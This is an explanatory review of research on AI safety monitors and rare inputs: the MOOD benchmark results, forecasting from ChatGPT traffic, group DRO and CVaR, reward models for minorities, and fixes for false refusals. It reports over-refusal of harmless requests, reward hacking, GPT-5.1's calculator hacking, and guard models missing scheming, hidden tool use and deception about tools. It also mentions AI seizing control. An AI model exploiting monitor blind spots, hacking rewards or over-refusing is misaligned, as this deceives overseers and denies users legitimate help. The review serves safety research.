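| Average of the seven novel kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The guard model lost about two-thirds of its recall on average when inputs were novel. The detectors recovered only a little of this, and almost none for insecure code and deception about tools. Perplexity helps little with the playlist because only a few tokens in the conversation are unusual, and averaging them with the rest hides them. An ensemble of five guard models also didn't help (29.5%), because they tended to make the same mistakes.

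Detection improved slowly with model size. A Qwen2.5 guard model with 32 billion parameters caught 28.5% of the novel failures on average, while a 1.5-billion-parameter version combined with both detectors caught 29.9%.

Detectors also flag unfamiliar conversations that are harmless. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the monitor with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them, while the guard model alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's data cut the false alarms to 7.6% without lowering the average share of failures caught. Those 20 examples turned a novel kind of input into a thinly covered one, but somebody first had to notice the false alarms and confirm that the conversations were harmless.

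The failures in MOOD are new only relative to the training that taught the monitors what to flag. The underlying models had very likely read about flattery and insecure code in pretraining. Feng and colleagues argue that companies' models are in a similar position when a new failure appears, because models mostly learn what counts as unsafe in post-training.

The researchers also had a language model search samples of the training data for each excluded kind of failure. It usually reported very few matches, which the researchers attribute mostly to the language model's errors. The exception was controlling behavior, with reported matches in 7.8% of the guard model's training data. The guard model caught this "novel" failure more often than any other, so some of it may have been rare in the training data rather than absent from it.

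### Does more varied training data make novelty less of a problem?

Training a monitor on enough kinds of failure might teach it to recognize kinds it has never seen. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding six of the seven failure sets to the training data and testing on the one left out. For Gemma 2 9B, the average share of failures caught rose from 31.3% to 51.8%, a bigger gain than the detectors gave.

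Some of that gain arises because the two kinds of deception about tools resemble each other, so training on one helps with the other. To separate such overlaps from more general learning, the researchers also trained six guard models, each with one of the added sets, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. One model trained on everything did much better than the six together on scheming (81.6% against 58.4%) and hidden tool use (40.7% against 23.5%), but slightly worse on jailbreaks, flattery and controlling behavior.

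Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone, but their comparison may slightly understate its value. Each of the six models could flag a different 1% of safe conversations, so together they might raise up to six times as many false alarms as the single model.

Image models show a similar limit. *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) found that more training data reduced error on test images that were like a mixture of the training images, but not always on test images that were very different from the training images.

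### Which problem deserves priority?

Feng and colleagues think that developers will always face inputs they didn't anticipate, and that the danger will grow as people use AI for more important work. On this view, novel inputs deserve priority over known weaknesses, which a developer can at least measure and correct. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) provides some support. It tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts. One had an AUC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but only 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. Its chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

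But an unfamiliar dataset may contain familiar attacks in different proportions or a different style, rather than new ones. The opposing view is that much of what looks like a change of distribution is an increase in the kinds of input the model already handled badly. If so, developers should focus on finding those inputs before they become common.

The best evidence for this view comes from ChatGPT. When Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error in their GPT-5.4 forecasts, changes in users' messages accounted for errors of at most a factor of about 2.5, much less than flaws in the simulation did. That comparison used GPT-5.4's actual conversations, so it included any novel inputs that had arrived by then. A factor of 2.5 is far smaller than the hundredfold change in the example above, although a category such as hate speech can stay stable overall while one small part of it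 becomes much more common.

Models can also fail in novel ways on familiar inputs. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared even in replays of old WildChat conversations, where only the model's response was new. But that response is a novel input for a monitor that reads it. Three of MOOD's seven failure sets similarly pair ordinary prompts with unusual replies. A company could therefore see little change in what its users ask and still need a monitor that can handle novel responses.

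The evidence does settle some narrower questions. Monitors can lose most of their recall on kinds of failure that were missing from their training data, and reweighting can't reveal those losses. Recent conversations were also a good guide to the next few months of ordinary ChatGPT use, at least for the 20 kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI tracked.

Neither MOOD nor the ChatGPT study shows which problem causes more harm. Every failure in MOOD's seven test sets is meant to be novel, so the benchmark can't show how often novel failures occur. The ChatGPT study covered only one company's consumer product. It left out business accounts, Codex and the programming interface that other companies build on, which seem the most likely places for new tools and uses to appear. It also left out temporary chats, which people may prefer for subjects they don't want saved.

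Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden jump in what models can do. OpenAI adds that a major product change, a new tool or a world event could make past traffic a poor guide. With public conversations from WildChat, the simulation picked the better of two OpenAI models 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Those conversations also came from ChatGPT users, so they don't show whether the findings apply to other companies. Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to run the same comparison on their own models.

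A more direct test would check whether the training data contained anything similar to each of a sample of confirmed failures from real use. This would be laborious, since tools for explaining drops in accuracy mostly work on tables of data. According to *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), its method needs more work before it can analyze text or images directly. Outsiders could already search Olmo's training data, which is public, but they would still need a record of its failures in ordinary use.

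## How much weight should rare regions get in training?

Developers who find a region where the model performs poorly can collect more examples from it or give the existing examples more weight in training. Either option takes effort and can make the model worse elsewhere, so developers need a way to decide which regions to prioritize.

### Expected harm

A natural starting point is a region's expected harm:

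expected harm = number of uses × region's probability × failure rate in the region × cost per failure.

The table compares two invented regions for a chatbot that receives a billion queries a day.

| | Minor sports leagues | Unusual drug combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of queries | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Failure rate | 50% | 10% |
| Failures a day | 50,000 | 10 |
| Cost per failure | $0.10 | $10,000 |
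| Expected harm a day | $5,000 | $100,000 |

Rarity alone doesn't determine which questions should get more weight. The drug questions are 1,000 times rarer than the sports questions, and the model fails on them less often, but its errors on them cause 20 times as much total harm. If pharmacists caught most of those errors and the average cost fell to $100, the harm would be only $1,000 a day and the sports questions would take priority.

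The failure rate is often the least certain number. If 1,000 tests on drug combinations showed no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which would cost $3,000 a day.

Ordinary training ignores how much harm a failure would cause. To minimize expected harm, a developer would weight each example by the harm of failing on it, so a drug question would count 100,000 times as much as a sports question. But a million training examples would probably include no drug questions of this kind, so the developer would have to collect some before weighting could help.

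### Four training objectives

Suppose 99% of the training examples come from a majority group and 1% from a minority group, and training can produce any of three models. To keep the arithmetic simple, every example in a group has the same loss. There are four common ways to choose:

- **Average loss** weights each group by its share of the examples.
- **Group reweighting** uses other weights, here one half for each group.
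- **Worst-group training**, or group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest.
- **Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of examples, here 5%. For models A and B below, that includes the whole minority and 4% from the majority.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority loss | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.12 | |
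| Minority loss | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.12 | |
| Average loss | 0.025 | 0.032 | 0.120 | A |
| Equal group weights | 0.260 | 0.115 | 0.120 | B |
| Worst group | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.120 | C |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.116 | 0.064 | 0.120 | B |

With α = 100%, CVaR is the average loss. With α = 1%, it covers only the minority in models A and B, and minimizing it selects C, as group DRO does. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that worst-case training can be seen as the limit as α approaches zero.

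During training, group DRO repeatedly raises the weight of groups with high loss and updates the model using those weights. Groups can be kinds of people or topics, but *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty, because frequent or easy prompts can dominate an average. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes a version for preference training that also scales the weights by group size so that small groups are not at a disadvantage.

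Group reweighting and group DRO require a group label for every training example. CVaR doesn't, but it can't distinguish a rare case from a labeling mistake. Suppose a million examples include 100 from a rare region and 10,000 with the wrong label. A good model will have a high loss on the wrong labels, so the 1% of examples with the highest loss could consist almost entirely of mistakes, and training on them would make the model worse.

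Group weights can also amplify labeling mistakes. If 5 of the 100 rare examples are mislabeled and each rare example counts 100 times, those 5 mistakes count as 500. Cao (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, proves that an algorithm can get within a constant factor of the best worst-group result despite arbitrary label errors. The proof covers only a single artificial neuron, so it gives little idea of how much label errors would harm a language model.

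### What worst-group training costs

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks. The first was telling waterbirds from landbirds, with only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images. The second was recognizing blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up 1,387 of 162,770 images. The third was judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The smallest group there was sentences that follow but contain a negation such as "never".

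At first, group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three tasks. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, so the loss was close to zero in every group and reweighting the groups had little effect. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that a network can memorize the few minority examples while still relying on a shortcut for everything else. For example, a model can memorize 56 photographs of waterbirds on land without learning to ignore the background.

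Group DRO worked much better when a penalty on large parameters or early stopping kept the networks from fitting every training example. The table compares ordinary training, run to completion, with group DRO stopped early.

| Accuracy on test data | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 93.2% | 60.0% | 86.0% |
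| Blond hair | 94.8% | 91.8% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5% | 81.4% | 65.7% | 77.7% |

These are large gains for the worst group, but the lost accuracy affects many more cases. Suppose a company used the blond-hair model on 100,000 similar photographs, and blond men were the worst group. Group DRO would prevent about 400 errors on blond men and cause about 3,400 more on everyone else. By the expected-harm formula, this is worthwhile only if an error on a blond man does at least eight and a half times as much harm as any other error.

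Accuracy also drops more from training to test for small groups. With a strong penalty on large parameters, it fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group of birds and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding *C*/√*n* to each group's loss before picking the worst group, where *n* is the group's number of examples and *C* is a constant. The added term is ten times as large for a group of 100 examples as for a group of 10,000.

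CVaR has been harder to evaluate on language models. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied it to the reward in preference training. For each prompt, they averaged the reward over the worst fraction of responses, then averaged the results over prompts. This targets rare outputs, but rare prompts are still weighted only by how often they appear.

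In one task, a small model (70 million parameters) completed movie reviews, and a classifier scored how positive they were from 0 to 1. When trained on the worst 90% of responses, the model averaged 0.29 on its worst 20% and 0.89 on its worst 80%. Training on the worst 10% instead raised the first average to 0.66 and lowered the second to 0.79, though that drop was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was around 0.25. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since training on the worst 10% improved both averages on two other tasks, about toxic and harmful text.

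Liu and colleagues also trained a single model that takes α as an input. It scored 0.67 and 0.90 on the movie reviews when they set α to match each test. An operator could set such a model to be more cautious for medical advice than for fiction.

### Reward models for minority preferences

Developers face the same choice when people disagree about which responses are good. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset with five types of preference. Two majority types accounted for 60% and 25% of users, and three minority types for 5% each. The table shows how often different reward models correctly predicted which of two responses a user preferred.

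| Reward model | Minority users | Majority users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalized | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalized, with extra weight on minorities | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| Personalized, then trained only on minorities | 82.7% | 49.4% |

The ordinary reward model did worse than a coin flip for minority users, presumably because it applied the majority's tastes to people who often wanted the opposite. Training only on the minorities reversed the problem. PAFO tries to get the benefits of specialization without this cost:

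1. Train a personalized reward model on everyone, giving it each user's identity and some of their past choices.
2. Make a copy for each minority group and train it further on that group's choices.
3. Train one final model to match the difference in scores that the right specialist gives each pair of responses, while also learning from the users' recorded choices.

The final model doesn't need a user's group as input, but it does need the user's identity and history. Most of the 43-point gain over the ordinary model came from this personal information, and the specialists added only about 5 points. But personal information didn't always help, since two other personalized methods scored 30.9% and 33.7% for minority users.

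Zhao and colleagues argue that reweighting helps minorities at the majority's expense. Reweighting lowered majority accuracy by 2 points here, but on their second dataset it raised majority accuracy slightly, from 89.3% to 90.1%. PAFO reached 91.1%. These tests measure how often the reward model agrees with recorded choices, not how well a policy trained on it would behave.

### Penalizing uncertain rewards

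If developers can't collect enough judgments, they can make training rely less on scores that are uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each possible action as

score = μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)).

Here μ is the average value that several estimators assign to the action, σₘ measures how much they disagree, and σₕ measures how much the annotators disagree about the action's reward. The constants λ, α and β set the size of the penalty. If the penalty term λ(ασₘ + βσₕ) equals 1, an action with an estimated value of 10 scores 5, so the system would instead choose an action that is certain to be worth 6.

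Singha tested this on a 10-by-10 grid with three traps that paid misleading rewards. Visits to the traps fell 93.6% compared with a standard method, from about 4,290 to 274. The observed reward fell from 166 to 1, mostly because the system stopped collecting the traps' rewards. In another grid experiment, the true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0, so the system did less damage but still lost more than it gained. It also learned slowly, settling on a strategy only after about 400 of 500 rounds.

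Singha designed the test's three simulated annotators to disagree about the traps, which made their uncertainty, σₕ, an unusually good guide to the places to avoid. The method assumes that rewards are more uncertain where they are more wrong, which may not hold for a language model's reward model. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* suggests that scores for rare preferences are overconfident, and the five guard models in the MOOD experiments tended to make the same mistakes. An uncertainty penalty would also lower the scores of good responses in regions with little training data, which could teach a policy to avoid unusual but correct answers. Singha's experiments used grids and simulated robots, so they don't show how common either problem would be in a chatbot.

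### Separating harmless requests from harmful ones

To reduce false refusals, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, added a step before safety training that changes how the model represents requests. They found that harmful requests and harmless ones with alarming words, such as "How to kill a python process", have similar gradients, so teaching a model to refuse the first kind makes it more likely to refuse the second.

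They took 250 harmless requests of this sort and 500 harmful ones, and used contrastive training to make the model's internal activity similar within each set and different between the sets. They then gave the model ordinary safety training.

With contrastive training, the share of harmless OR-Bench requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered rose from 34% to 71%, while its share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 95% to 94%. Llama-3-8B went from answering 59% of harmless requests to 85%, and its share of safe responses fell from 93% to 91%. Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions also dropped from 45% to 39%, and a language model judge chose its answers over those of the version without contrastive training only 46% of the time.

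Adding harmless requests from the same source, with answers, to ordinary safety training helped much less. It raised Qwen's rate to 53% and left Llama's at 59%. How much a few hundred rare examples help can therefore depend on how developers use them, not only on how much weight each one gets.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed the answers in the safety data instead. Those answers usually begin with a stock refusal and then explain the danger. When they kept only the explanation, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmless requests on XSTest rose from 39% to 71%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

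Neither method helps much when a malware analyst and an attacker ask the same question in the same words.

### Can developers fix failures as they appear?

Developers could wait for failures, add them to the training data and retrain, instead of deciding on weights in advance. Paul Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, describes when this would be enough. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so developers have time to collect new data and retrain before the damage adds up. AI systems must also be unable to corrupt the training process or seize control quickly. When users start sending a new kind of input, the model may do badly until retraining corrects it.

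Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that does what people want, below a constant times

ρ × *k* × √*T*.

The average loss per decision is then proportional to ρ*k*/√*T*, which shrinks towards zero as *T* grows.

Standard theory guarantees this for convex training losses, where any local minimum is also a global minimum. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly. The argument also depends on having a good measure of how valuable each decision is. Christiano treats the low-stakes case as a simpler problem to solve before dealing with catastrophes, and doesn't claim that the real world is low-stakes.

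A limit on the total loss barely constrains performance in rare regions, even when the stakes are low. Suppose a model always fails, with the maximum loss, in a region that receives 1 in 10,000 queries. The region's total loss is 0.0001 × *T* × ρ. If retraining takes effect after only 1,000 queries and the constant is 1, this loss stays within the limit until the model has answered 100 trillion queries, which would take about 270 years at a billion a day. Real models may learn much faster, but the limit doesn't guarantee that they will.

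*What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that fixing problems as they come up can't work when most of the value or risk lies in rare cases. Its first example is a fire insurer that prevents each kind of fire after it happens but still has an infinite expected loss from rarer, larger ones. But the example's numbers imply a finite loss if their pattern continues, because claims of $5 million every 11 months average about $450,000 a month, while claims of $25 million every 125 months average only $200,000. A commenter pointed out that an insurer's payouts have an upper limit, and the author agreed that most long-tail problems come from many unrelated rare events rather than a few enormous ones.

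The second example makes that case better. The post describes a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a new problem, and puts the number of possible places for problems at a trillion. There are only about 1.2 billion ways to choose six different subsystems, but that is still far too many to fix one by one. Another commenter objected that a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely, and that real cars fail in simpler ways, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for one riding it.

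The disagreement depends largely on how many other failures each fix prevents. Suppose a model has 10,000 weak regions, each receiving one query in a million, and its developers fix ten a week. Repairing all of them will take about 19 years if each fix helps only one region, but ten weeks if each fix also repairs 99 others.

The evidence suggests that fixes carry over better between similar failures than between different ones. Lu and colleagues' 250 harmless requests also improved results on four benchmarks not used in training, and safety examples in some languages helped in others. But monitors trained on six of MOOD's seven kinds of failure caught only about half the cases of the remaining kind, and retraining the counseling reward model left new weaknesses for the policy to exploit.

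Fixing failures as they appear is therefore reasonable for mistakes that do little harm and resemble each other, provided somebody notices them, as OpenAI did before its mental-health repairs. It is a poor plan for requests for help with biological weapons, where the first failure could kill many people before anyone retrains the model.

### Who bears the cost?

Two models can have the same expected harm but distribute it very differently. A model that is wrong 2% of the time on average could be wrong half the time in Amharic, and a person who writes only in Amharic gains nothing from its accuracy in English.

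Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that these losses can accumulate for the same people. Someone with minority preferences about formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them in all three ways. If 60% of people share the majority preference on each, and the three are independent, only about 22% are in the majority on all three, and about 6% are in the minority on all three.

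Gârbacea argues that personalization can help minorities without hurting the majority. The PAFO results support this for reward models on two datasets. But Gârbacea warns that personalized models could manipulate people or show them only what they already agree with, and proposes keeping the same safety limits for everyone.

Failures on rare inputs can harm people other than the user. When a safety classifier misses abuse images of Black children, those children are harmed. When a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in Khmer, the person who asked may be satisfied and someone else may be hurt. In both cases, the person who sent the input is unlikely to complain.

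Small groups of users also send few complaints, so a company that fixes whatever it hears about most will fix their problems last. It could instead set a maximum failure rate for every group, even where that raises total expected harm, but this would protect only the groups that somebody has labeled.
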